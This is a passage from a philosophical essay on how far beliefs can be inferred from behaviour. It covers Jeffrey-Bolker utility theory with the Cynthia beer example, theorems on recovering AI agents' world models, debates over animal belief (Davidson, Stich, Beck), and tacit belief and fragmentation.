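The trade-off between belief and desire has an exact mathematical form in the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's theory, a person ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. Each proposition has a probability P and a utility U. If A and B cannot both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

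U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Bolker (1967) presented the theorem that connects such rankings to numbers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, we can find a P and a U that generate them. Broome (1990) sets out these conditions in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. For example, if she prefers A to B and the two exclude each other, "A or B" must fall between them in her ranking. The theory also assumes that we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so no description of how things might be is the most detailed.

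But the preferences do not determine P and U uniquely. We can replace them with

P′ = P(cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be greater than 0, which ensures that U′ rises whenever U does. Second, cU + d must be positive for every proposition, so that no probability becomes zero or negative. Third, cU + d must equal 1 for the tautology, the proposition that is true whatever happens, so that its probability stays at 1.

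Suppose Cynthia thinks exactly one of three things awaits her in the kitchen: beer in the fridge, only juice in the fridge, or a flood from a broken pipe. She gives each a probability of 1/3, and their utilities are 1, 0 and −1, so the tautology has a utility of 0. Choosing a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 satisfies all three conditions and gives the following.

| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
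| Beer | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Beer or juice | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Juice | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Beer or flood | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice or flood | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Flood | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both utility columns put the propositions in the same order, with the same three tied in the middle, so every preference is unchanged. Cynthia thinks beer and a flood are equally likely if P describes her beliefs. If P′ does, she thinks beer is three times as likely as a flood, but she also cares less about beer and dreads a flood more. Her preferences therefore do not even settle whether she thinks beer is more likely than a flood. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that this holds in general, because two probability functions in this setting that ranked all propositions in the same order of probability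 would have to be the same function.

This result concerns how strongly Cynthia believes things, not how specific her beliefs are. P and P′ each assign a probability to both "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door", and neither gives the more specific content the higher probability. The theory has no way to represent Cynthia retrieving one of these beliefs while leaving the other in storage.

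The probabilities become unique if Cynthia's utilities have no upper or lower limit. A sufficiently terrible proposition would make cU + d negative if c were greater than 0, and a sufficiently wonderful one would do so if c were less than 0. So c must be 0, which makes d equal to 1 and P′ equal to P. Broome notes that it is hard to say what would make preferences unbounded in this way. They need not involve extreme desires, because the same preferences can sometimes be represented both by a utility function with no upper limit and by one that has an upper limit. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* gives a geometric version of the condition. We could also fix the probabilities by asking Cynthia which of any two propositions she thinks more likely, but that would rely on something besides her preferences.

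Leonard Savage's older theory does yield unique probabilities, because it uses more preferences. Savage asked people to rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event. As Broome observes, many of these gambles are causally impossible. Someone might have to imagine that tomorrow's weather depends on a coin toss. Savage's result also requires that a prize be worth the same to a person whatever else happens. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* shows that a person's preferences do not guarantee this, and that without this assumption infinitely many probability functions fit those preferences. For instance, if an umbrella is worth twice as much to Cynthia in the rain as we assumed, we will overestimate how likely she thinks rain is.

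Even the preferences go beyond what we can observe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices, not as the choices themselves. Cynthia can prefer juice to a flood without ever having to choose between them.

### Recovering a model of the world

Researchers at Google DeepMind have recently proved theorems about how much we can infer about an agent's world model (its picture of how its environment works) from its behavior. They had artificial agents in mind, but the proofs don't depend on what an agent is made of.

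*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks what we can predict about an agent's behaviour in a new setting after watching it in another. The paper assumes that the agent acts as if guided by a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others and on hidden factors, and that it chooses whatever this model predicts will be best on average. It also assumes that we can observe the utility the agent is trying to maximize, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where we watched it. The paper calls this last assumption grounding.

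Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the five have high blood pressure. The outcomes are as follows:

- Among patients with high blood pressure, A helps one type and B helps both.
- Among the other three types, A helps one and B helps a different one.

B helps more patients overall, so the AI prefers it. Suppose that another drug then gives everyone high blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that make the same predictions about the original patients but different predictions about this new situation. In one model, B helps 80 percent of patients and A helps 20 percent, so an AI with that model would choose B. In the other, B helps 40 percent and A helps 80 percent, so an AI with that model would choose A. We could not have told the two AIs apart by watching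 them treat the original patients, however long we watched.

We can still set limits on what the AI believes. The two types who already had high blood pressure will respond as before, so B helps at least 40 percent of patients in the new situation and A helps at least 20 percent. The remaining 60 percent could respond in any way. B's success rate lies between 40 and 100 percent, and A's between 20 and 80 percent. So the AI could believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better. Without the observations, the range would have been from 100 points worse to 100 points better.

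Bellot and colleagues prove general versions of these limits. The range narrows if the agent is grounded in several settings. If the agent knows that something about a variable has changed but we know nothing about how, no past behavior can rule out any decision. They also relax their assumptions one at a time. If the AI's predictions about the original patients are only approximately right, for example, the range widens to between 55 points worse and 88 points better. If the AI is pursuing a goal of its own that may have no connection with the utility we observe, the limits disappear. This is the trade-off between belief and desire again, since an unknown goal can make up for any difference in the model.

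Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a more optimistic result by assuming that we can give the agent its goals. They consider an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent must be able to pursue any goal made up of at most n steps, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that some action leads from one state to another, we can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

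√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose an action works 70 percent of the time, and the agent will try it ten times. It can aim for at most r successes or for more than r. A perfect agent aims for more than r when r is 6 or less, and switches to the other goal when r reaches 7. From that switch, we can infer that the probability is about 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, but using goals with more tries makes up for this. With a success probability of 0.5 and 101 tries, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one that does only half as well as possible.

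Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents violated the assumptions because each failed completely at some goals, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result depends on goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, we can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely any outcome is.

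The main theorem also concerns what the agent must have learned about its real environment, which may differ from what it believes. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers the agent's own model if we assume that it has one and acts nearly optimally according to it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is not competent in its real environment, we can construct a false model that makes its behavior look competent.

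Richens and colleagues can recover the model because they know the goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that nobody can recover both the model and the goal from behavior without further assumptions, since many pairs of model and goal would produce the same actions. It adds that the theorems don't show whether an agent represents its model internally. Bellot and colleagues also set that question aside, and they count any statement about probabilities that follows from the model as a belief. If we recovered Cynthia's model of her kitchen perfectly and used "belief" in their sense, she would have a belief about every item on Schwitzgebel's list, each with its own probability, but her model would not record which one she had retrieved on the couch.

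## Can we say exactly what a dog believes?

Unlike Cynthia, who can at least tell us what she expected to find in the fridge, a dog can't tell us what it expected to find up a tree. Philosophers were arguing about what dogs believe long before Schwitzgebel gave his beer example.

In "Thoughtless Brutes", from the early 1970s, Norman Malcolm imagines his dog chasing the neighbor's cat. The cat runs toward an oak, but swerves at the last moment and goes up a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, so it rears up against the oak, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm held that this would very probably be right.

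In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson discusses a dog that seems to believe a cat went up an oak, which is the oldest tree in view. He found it hard to make sense of asking whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree, or the same tree as last time. These questions make sense for a person, who can believe that the cat went up that oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, just as Lois Lane can believe that Superman is strong without believing that Clark Kent is. If we can't draw such distinctions for the dog, Davidson thought, we should doubt that we are describing a belief at all.

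Malcolm's defenders can reply that we are only saying which tree the dog's belief is about, not how the dog thinks of it. Davidson answered that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow. To think of it as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one is essential, but unless the dog had a good number of them, we would have no reason to call its belief a belief about a tree. Each depends on further beliefs, and Davidson thought we would soon come to some that we have no idea how to test for in a dog.

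According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, some philosophers think this argument proves too much. No two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so it might follow that no two people can have beliefs about the same cat. Davidson required a large stock of true beliefs but did not say that everyone's had to be the same, which weakens the objection. He also left open how large the stock had to be, and a dog that has chased cats for years may have quite a few beliefs about them.

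### Does belief need language?

Davidson admitted that the network of beliefs suggests only that there can't be much thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he argued that a creature needs the concept of belief to have beliefs, and needs language to have that concept.

Davidson based the first step of his argument on surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. A loud noise could startle him without his having any beliefs about it, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice that his belief was false, which requires a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that a creature can have one belief only if it has many others, and that any creature with that many beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise. It must therefore understand that the world may differ from what it believes.

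For the second step, Davidson pointed out that two speakers who talk about the same object, and sometimes disagree about it, have this understanding. He admitted that he could not show this was the only way to get it, and offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of an object but not its distance. To work out the distance, she needs a second point of view, and Davidson thought another speaker provides one.

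Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), objects that the argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". If having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, then children acquire it at about four, as most developmental psychologists think. But children of two and three can tell us what they want and where they think a ball is, so they have beliefs without the concept. If having it means only understanding that the world may differ from what one took it to be, babies seem to have it before they can talk, because they look longer at events that violate their expectations. Davidson could reply that these babies are merely startled, but he would then need a way to distinguish surprise from being startled without relying on speech. Otherwise, he would be assuming what he set out to prove.

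Davidson accepted that we explain what dogs do by citing beliefs, and that we often have no better explanation. He compared us to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and says that one of them wants to destroy an airplane. Her explanation is useful to her but false. Couto (2022) argues that Davidson was therefore a skeptic, who held that we can never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. This reading fits much of what he wrote about evidence, but it is harder to reconcile with *Rational Animals*, where he states his thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language".

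### Fido's bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thinks there are good arguments on both sides. His argument for animal beliefs starts with a man who sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator and goes to get some hours later. Stich finds it hard to imagine explaining this without mentioning what the man believes and wants. Fido, a dog who sees his master bury a meaty bone and later paws at the spot, seems to call for the same kind of explanation. Since humans and dogs are related and behave alike in many ways, it would be odd if beliefs explained the man's trip but not Fido's digging.

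The opposing argument is that we cannot say what Fido believes. "There is a meaty bone in the yard" may not describe his belief, because he knows so little about bones. He has no idea where they come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He might happily chew a plastic bone coated in flavored soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones, and could never learn better, we would hesitate to say that she had beliefs about them. The same doubt applies to "meaty", "yard" and "buried".

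David Armstrong had offered a way out in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). He thought that when we say what a dog believes, we pick out the things its belief is about and leave open how the dog thinks of them. Suppose we say that Fido believes his master is at the door. On Armstrong's account, Fido has a belief of the form R(a, b), in which

- a is a canine concept that picks out the man we call his master,
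- b is a canine concept that picks out the door, and
- R is a canine concept that applies to much the same pairs of things as our word "at".

The exact content of Fido's belief is then something we haven't yet discovered. Armstrong thought that finding it might take animal psychologists generations.

Stich objects that ordinary English doesn't work this way. We sometimes swap one name for another in a belief report, but we don't swap general descriptions that happen to apply to the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the department chairman is going to sit in on his class. By coincidence, the people who will sit in are exactly those who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born, but Armstrong's account would allow this inference. Stich concedes that Armstrong could avoid the problem by inventing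 a verb, "believes*", and using it for animals.

He thinks his other objection goes deeper. Suppose psychologists tested Fido and compiled a complete list of the shapes, textures and chemical properties that make him treat something as a bone. We would know which objects fall under his concept, but we still could not state his belief. Fido doesn't believe that there is an object in front of him with such-and-such a molecular structure, because he knows no chemistry.

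Some philosophers, including Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez, reply that we can stipulate what our words mean when we apply them to animals. We could coin the word "fone" for whatever sets off Fido's response, and say he believes there is a fone in the yard. We would then know which objects he will dig for, which is often what we want to know, but not how he thinks of them, so this achieves little more than Armstrong's loose reports did.

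### Stich's diagnosis

Stich concludes that the difficulty comes from the way we assign contents, not from our ignorance about dogs. We are comfortable saying what someone believes about a subject only if she shares a large part of our network of beliefs about it. Davidson thought the network had to be largely true, but Stich thinks it has to be largely like ours, because someone who lacked most of our beliefs about bones would be just as hard to interpret even if none of her beliefs were false.

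We expect a belief to interact with desires, perceptions and other beliefs in ways that explain behavior, and we expect to be able to state its content. The beliefs of people we know meet both expectations. Fido has states that meet the first, but we can't say exactly what he believes. The same might be true of a scientist in the distant future who is explaining a theory unlike any of ours to her students.

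It seems perverse to say that the scientist has no beliefs. But Stich argues that if we count states as beliefs when we can't state their content, we can't readily call them true or false. If we don't count them, whether a creature has beliefs depends on how much it resembles us, and a science of behavior has no use for such a category. He thinks our everyday concept of belief doesn't settle whether to count them. Paraphrasing his young son, he says that animals have beliefs a little bit, and a little bit they don't. This indeterminacy is about whether Fido's state is a belief, not about which of several contents it has.

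The worry about truth seems overstated. If a neighbor takes the bone overnight and Fido digs for it in the morning, Fido is mistaken, and we can say so without knowing how he thinks of bones.

### Missing concepts and missing detail

Fido's case combines two difficulties. He may lack our concepts, in which case every sentence with "bone" in it misdescribes him, however vague or detailed it is. And even if we let "bone" stand for whatever he digs for, we can't tell from his digging how specific his belief is. He may believe that there is a bone in the yard, in the yard near the fence, or in the yard near the fence under the loose soil, and each of these beliefs entails the ones before it. Davidson's question about the oldest tree in sight concerns concepts rather than specificity, since neither "the cat went up that oak" nor "the cat went up the oldest tree in sight" entails the other.

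The difficulty about concepts mostly goes away with a human speaker. Cynthia knows what beer and Lucky Lager are, and she understands every sentence on Schwitzgebel's list. The difficulty about specificity remains, and language makes it worse, because Cynthia can have beliefs about brands and prices that Fido can't, so more beliefs could explain what she does. Even if Davidson was right that only speakers have beliefs, his argument wouldn't tell us which of her many beliefs led Cynthia to go to the fridge.

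Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, focuses on the difficulty of saying which concepts an animal has. He discusses Sarah, a research chimpanzee. When researchers showed her someone who couldn't reach some bananas, she picked out a stick rather than a key. When they showed her someone trapped in a cage, she picked out the key. The researchers concluded that she had the concepts of intention, belief and knowledge, but others doubted that these human concepts captured how Sarah saw things. Teaching her a simple language didn't settle the matter, because people then disagreed about what her words meant.

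Beck argues that we translate a foreign sentence by matching its words to ours, and that animal thoughts have no parts that match our words. He compares the task to translating the Mona Lisa. "A woman is smirking slyly" doesn't specify which of many sly smirks she has. A list of colored pixels captures every detail, but it only gives instructions for copying the picture, as a list of keystrokes would for a newspaper's front page. Describing Fido's thought with a list of chemical properties fails for a similar reason. On this view, an animal's thought may be as definite as the smile in the painting, though we can describe it only approximately.

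As evidence that animal thought has such a different structure, Beck notes that even Sarah never mastered the syntax that three-year-olds pick up without effort. But this is evidence about which languages she could learn, so a follower of Fodor could accept it and still hold that she thought in an inner language.

Beck's argument may also apply to people. In a 2012 paper, he wrote that we distort the representations of our own "core cognition" when we put them into words. Core cognition is the basic grasp of things like objects, space and number that we share with many animals. If such a representation guides Cynthia's hand to the shelf, none of the sentences on Schwitzgebel's list states its content exactly.

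### Varying one thing at a time

Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (2020), think we can often tell that an animal has beliefs before we know what they are, by looking at how flexibly it uses information. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest whenever they smell oleic acid, and we can predict this without knowing what else is going on in the ant. A piping plover fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. It can learn which people are harmless, but it uses what it learns only for this routine. A belief, by contrast, can lead to many different actions, because it combines with whatever else the creature believes and wants. Starzak and Newen hold that animals' states can be more or less belief-like, depending on how freely those states combine.

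Starzak and Newen also think Stich asks for more precision than we demand when we describe people's beliefs. A three-year-old who believes that Uncle Bob is coming tomorrow can't define "uncle", yet her belief explains why she is painting him a picture. We make allowances for her age, and they suggest we can make similar allowances for a species.

Researchers can narrow down what an animal believes by changing one feature of its situation and seeing whether its behavior changes. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), a press release about the paper, describes birds that hide both worms and peanuts. If the birds get hungry within a few hours, they look for the worms first, because they prefer them. After long enough for the worms to spoil, the birds go to the peanuts instead. Only the delay has changed, so the birds must be keeping track of time as well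 as place.

Rats in an eight-arm maze can keep track of time, place and type of food together. They can learn that ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning means chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They can also learn to treat the maze as two separate systems of three arms each and ignore the other two. Starzak and Newen take this flexibility as evidence that the rats have a structured representation of what is where and when, not just a fixed habit.

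This method can't separate features that always occur together. When a chimpanzee reacts to what another chimpanzee can see, it may be representing the other's *seeing*, or only the direction of its gaze. *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* treats this as a case of the more general problem of deciding what in the outside world an inner state represents. It adds that the researchers who disagree about chimpanzees don't agree on what counts as representing something.

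Even when researchers can separate the features, they learn more from this method about what an animal can distinguish than about what it retrieves on a given occasion, as with the tests on Cynthia. When a rat runs down arm 7 at midday, its behavior fits both the belief that there will be chocolate in that arm and the belief that there will be food there.

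## Can a mind store a few beliefs and derive the rest?

A rat that remembers there will be chocolate in arm 7 may not need a separate memory that there will be food there, as long as it treats chocolate as food. Many representationalists similarly think that a person stores representations only for a fairly small number of core beliefs, and that the rest of her beliefs are tacit.

Schwitzgebel shows how this would work for Cynthia in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. Suppose she stores "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". With the help of a few background beliefs, she can derive that there are:

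- fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, fewer than six, and so on without end;
- four bottles of beer in the door, because Lucky Lager is a beer;
- four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, because the door is part of the fridge;
- a few bottles of cheap beer in the fridge, because Lucky Lager is cheap.

One stored content can therefore support infinitely many beliefs, but it does not support everything Cynthia believes about the beer. She also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles of beer in the fridge, which doesn't follow from what is in the door. To derive that, she would need to store something else, such as that the fridge is too small to hold that many.

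### Zebras without overcoats

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, quote Dennett's well-known 1978 example. Nobody would be surprised to hear that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, but Dennett guessed that the thought had never occurred to his audience before. If they already believed it, they can hardly have had a stored representation of it.

Dennett also described an "extrapolator-deducer", a mechanism that might explain such beliefs by producing new representations from stored ones whenever a person needed them. Kaye (1990), in *Three Studies in Naturalized Philosophical Psychology*, traces what happened to this idea. Dennett eventually rejected the realist view of belief that the mechanism might have saved. In the same year, Hartry Field considered defining belief by a person's dispositions, but settled on storage together with a disposition to infer.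 William Lycan discussed the problem in "Tacit belief" (1986) and in a book two years later. He was sure that his wife believed she was less than 18 feet tall, and that nothing in her head represented this explicitly.

In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz summarizes Field and Lycan as holding that a person implicitly stores whatever follows immediately from a sentence she has stored. Mark Crimmins and Pat Manfredi returned to the subject of tacit belief in 1992 and 1993, after which the discussion largely stopped. Schwitzgebel says some of these philosophers regarded tacit belief as a discovery rather than a problem, but he thinks the discovery was useless because nobody went on to do much with it.

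### Too few beliefs or too many

Someone who accepts the distinction could still hold that believing something requires storing it. In *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, Devitt (1990) gives a strict version of this view, on which "Jones believes that broccoli causes erysipelas" (a skin infection) is true only if Jones has stored a mental sentence of the sort that the "that" clause specifies. Devitt allows more than one way of sorting mental sentences, for example by the conditions under which they are true or by their role in a person's thinking. But "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door" differ in both respects, so storing one is not storing the other.

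If Cynthia has stored ten of the billion contents that Schwitzgebel attributes to her, then on the strict view only one in a hundred million of those attributions is true. The false ones may well include "she believes there's beer in the fridge". We don't check what people have stored before we say such things, and Schwitzgebel sees no practical reason to start.

The other option is that a person believes whatever she can quickly derive from what she has stored. This makes the reports about Cynthia true, but Schwitzgebel thinks it gives people far too many beliefs. His example uses the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but few people believed it before they did the sum.

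Contradictions may make matters worse. Suppose Cynthia has stored both "my roommate is away this week" and "my roommate is not away this week", and has never considered them together. The first entails that either her roommate is away this week or the fridge is full of ketchup. Combined with the second, this entails that the fridge is full of ketchup. She could derive anything else in the same two steps, so if quick derivation is enough for belief, she tacitly believes everything.

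A representationalist can fairly reply that what matters is what Cynthia's mind would derive, not what a logician could derive for her. Nobody who has misplaced her roommate's schedule infers from this that there is ketchup in the fridge. But this reply doesn't help with 112, because people do work that out when asked.

### Dispositions to believe

Robert Audi's distinction between *dispositional beliefs* and *dispositions to believe* helps explain what is wrong with the example of 112. A dispositional belief is one that a person already has but is not thinking about, like the sleeping man's belief that plaid ties are hideous. A disposition to believe is only a readiness to form a belief that the person does not yet have. Despite the similar names, neither notion depends on dispositionalism being true.

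Kaye repeats an example that Lycan borrowed from Audi. A man at dinner is telling an exciting story, waving his arms and talking too loudly. If he considered whether he was talking too loudly, he would see at once that he was. But he has not considered it, and we would not say that he already believes it. He is merely disposed to believe it. Likewise, a person who knows the rule about digits is disposed to believe that 112 is not divisible by 3.

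Schwitzgebel accepts this distinction, though he thinks its boundary is fuzzy. He points out that it doesn't match the distinction between core and tacit beliefs. Cynthia has stored neither "there are fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door" nor "112 is not divisible by 3", but she can quickly derive both. A representationalist wants to count only the one about beer as a belief, and so needs another way to distinguish them.

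### Which derivations count?

Kaye points out that we often form new beliefs very quickly, so speed, the obvious difference, does not reliably distinguish them from beliefs we already held. Suppose someone makes a tactless remark at a party, her companion abruptly mentions the weather, and she realizes at once that he disapproved. She did not believe this before he spoke, yet she inferred it at least as fast as most of us could confirm that elephants don't wear pajamas.

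Counting the steps doesn't separate the two cases either, because the derivation about the beer is, if anything, longer. To get from the four Lucky Lagers in the door to "there are a few bottles of cheap beer in the fridge", Cynthia has to use the facts that Lucky Lager is a beer, that it is cheap, that the door is part of the fridge, and that four is a few. To show that 112 is not divisible by 3, she only has to add three digits, notice that 4 is not divisible by 3, and apply the divisibility rule.

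Kaye gives two counterexamples to the idea that we form new beliefs by conscious reasoning and derive tacit ones unconsciously. In the first, he comes home, sees his wife's coat, and finds himself thinking that she is in. The inference is unconscious, but the belief is new. In the second, someone tells him, "If I'm a conservative, then pigs can fly." He consciously works out that the speaker is not a conservative, and in doing so relies on the tacit belief that pigs can't fly, which he held all along.

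Psychologists might instead discover that the mind uses one process to draw out tacit beliefs and another to form new ones. Kaye asks us to suppose they find 23 processes of inference. To sort these into two groups, they would already need to know which of the resulting beliefs were new, and that is the distinction we hoped they would explain.

Other philosophers proposed, without appealing to derivation, that someone tacitly believes whatever she would agree to as soon as she considered it. Lycan replied with an imaginary people who cannot bear to be undecided. Whenever they first consider a question, they make a snap judgment that depends on whatever else is happening in their minds. They have countless dispositions to judge, but we would not say that they already held all these opinions. Requiring the judgment to rest on good evidence does not help either. A scientist who hears of a theory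 for the first time may see immediately that it explains all her data, and wonder why she had never thought of it. She did not believe the theory before she heard of it, even though she already had the evidence.

Crimmins's notion of a virtual belief is more promising. Roughly, someone tacitly believes something if it is *as if* she had an explicit belief with that content. Cynthia reaches for the right shelf, would be surprised by a fifth bottle, and plans her shopping accordingly, just as she would if she had stored "there are fewer than five bottles of Lucky Lager in the door". The man at the dinner table would lower his voice if he had stored "I'm talking too loudly", but he doesn't. The person who has not yet done the sum will hesitate over 112, if only briefly, unlike someone who had stored the answer. Crimmins's notion gives the intuitively right answer in all three cases, which none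 of the tests Kaye rejects does.

The drawback of Crimmins's account is that representations play a much smaller role in it. The way Cynthia acts and reacts makes it true that she has the tacit belief, and a dispositionalist would say the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry with Dennett's example of a chess computer. The computer nearly always brings its queen out early because of the way its strategies combine, although its programmers stored no such instruction and it cannot quickly derive one from the instructions they did store. A person could have a similar pattern of behavior, and we might want to call it a belief. But if representationalists count every belief-like pattern as a belief, whatever produces it, their view risks collapsing into dispositionalism or interpretationism. Crimmins can avoid a complete collapse by keeping explicit beliefs as the standard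 of comparison, but most of what we believe would still be a matter of our dispositions.

It may also be a mistake to demand a sharp line between what is believed and what is not. Quickness comes in degrees, so on Field's and Lycan's approach there is no exact point at which a content becomes too hard to derive to count as believed. Representationalists can accept this, because discreteness requires that a representation be either present or absent but does not apply to contents that have no representation of their own.

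### Believing only what is stored

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think a person literally believes only what she has stored. They don't count anything else she could infer as a belief, so they don't try to say which derivations qualify.

They defend this in reply to Schwitzgebel, who asks about someone who believes that there are eight planets. Does she also believe that there are fewer than 127, or that there are −*i*²*e*⁰√64, an elaborate way of writing 8? Schwitzgebel meant these as questions without clear answers. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat them as ordinary empirical questions, which psychologists might approach by measuring response times. On their view, she believes that there are fewer than 127 planets if and only if she has stored that claim. If she has never heard of imaginary numbers, she cannot even infer the second claim until she acquires the concept.

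Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum admit that their theory "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". They do not regard this as an objection, because people store and retrieve representations unconsciously, and everyday talk about belief is not a reliable guide to such processes. They draw on Schwitzgebel's own distinction between superficial and deep accounts. If animals on another planet looked and acted just like cats but had different DNA and a different evolutionary history, they would be cats on a superficial account but not on a deep one, however natural it would be to call them cats. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want a deep account of belief, and they expect it to override some of our everyday judgments.

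This answers the complaint about 112 and the threat from contradictions, since Cynthia has stored neither conclusion. But it also rules out many beliefs we seem to have. Kaye says that before he considered the matter, he did not believe that 78 × 67 = 5,226, and he had no beliefs about the contents of a room he had never entered. But once he had looked around his own room, he seemed to know that there were no anteaters in it, even though he had not thought about anteaters. If only stored contents count as beliefs, he had no more of a belief about the anteaters than about the multiplication. Audi was willing to accept something like this. He doubted that he had believed the sun was more than 100.542 miles away before the thought came to him, because he had never perceived it, inferred it, or encountered it in any other way.

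It is also hard to say what people do store. They act on beliefs that they probably can't remember ever consciously judging to be true, as when someone turns a doorknob because she believes that this will open the door. People also forget the exact form of their thoughts almost at once. Kaye could recall at best a single sentence of his own essay word for word, though he believed nearly all of it. This is weaker evidence against storage than he suggests, because someone can forget the English words and still retain an inner sentence with the same content. But we still can't find out what a person has stored by listing what she has thought.

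In his main objection, Kaye imagines two people, Romulus and Remus. Romulus has stored a representation with the content *p* and uses it in reasoning and in deciding what to do. Remus has instead stored "if *q*, then *p*" and "*q*", and he infers *p* on exactly the occasions when Romulus retrieves it. Remus also infers everything else that Romulus believes from other things. They act alike, make the same plans and give the same account of what they believe. If believing *p* requires storing it, Romulus believes *p* and Remus does not, which Kaye finds wildly implausible. He concludes that storage is irrelevant. On his account, believing *p* means being disposed to use a representation of *p* in reasoning and action whenever one forms such a representation.

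A defender of the deep account could say that Remus is like the animals that only look like cats. This would be more persuasive if Remus differed from Romulus in some way that psychologists cared about. A real Remus probably would, since inference takes time, but Kaye stipulates that there is no such difference. We therefore learn more from the story about the everyday concept of belief, which applies equally to both men, than about whether a science of the mind should distinguish them.

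### Storing beliefs in fragments

Philosophers introduced the metaphor of a "belief box" to explain how one representation can serve in different attitudes. Someone who fears that it will rain and someone who believes that it will can have the same representation and use it differently. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people misread the metaphor when they take it to mean that a person keeps all her beliefs in one place. On the separate question of where the mind keeps its representations, they favor *fragmentation*, the view that we store beliefs in separate groups that may be inconsistent with one another.

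Their main example comes from David Lewis. He once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but he did not notice for some time. This is easy to explain if he kept the beliefs in different fragments and used them on different occasions. Philosophers who reject representationalism, including Stalnaker, also accept fragmentation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that representationalists can explain it better because they can identify the fragments as groups of representations in different parts of the mind's architecture.

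They use the same resources to answer Schwitzgebel's example of slowly forgetting a name. A representation may still be stored when a person can no longer retrieve it, and access comes in degrees. Someone might recognize the name but not recall it, or recall it only with a hint. There could then be a fact about whether the name was still stored during the years when nobody could easily say whether the person believed it.

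Fragmentation limits the damage from contradictions, too. If Cynthia keeps "my roommate is away" and "my roommate is not away" in different fragments, and never uses both at once, she cannot derive the claim about ketchup from them. But fragmentation also limits which tacit beliefs she has. If the fragment she is using contains "there's Lucky Lager in the door" but not "Lucky Lager is cheap", she can't use it to derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

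A mind with several fragments may store the same content more than once, but exact duplicates do not increase the number of possible answers about which contents it retrieved. Suppose Cynthia has three fragments, one for shopping, one for relaxing at home and one for talking to her roommate, and each contains the same four contents about the beer. She has twelve stored items in all, so there are 2<sup>12</sup> − 1 = 4,095 possible answers to the question of which items she retrieved on the couch. There are only 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 possible answers to the question of which *contents* she retrieved, because every copy of an item has the same content.

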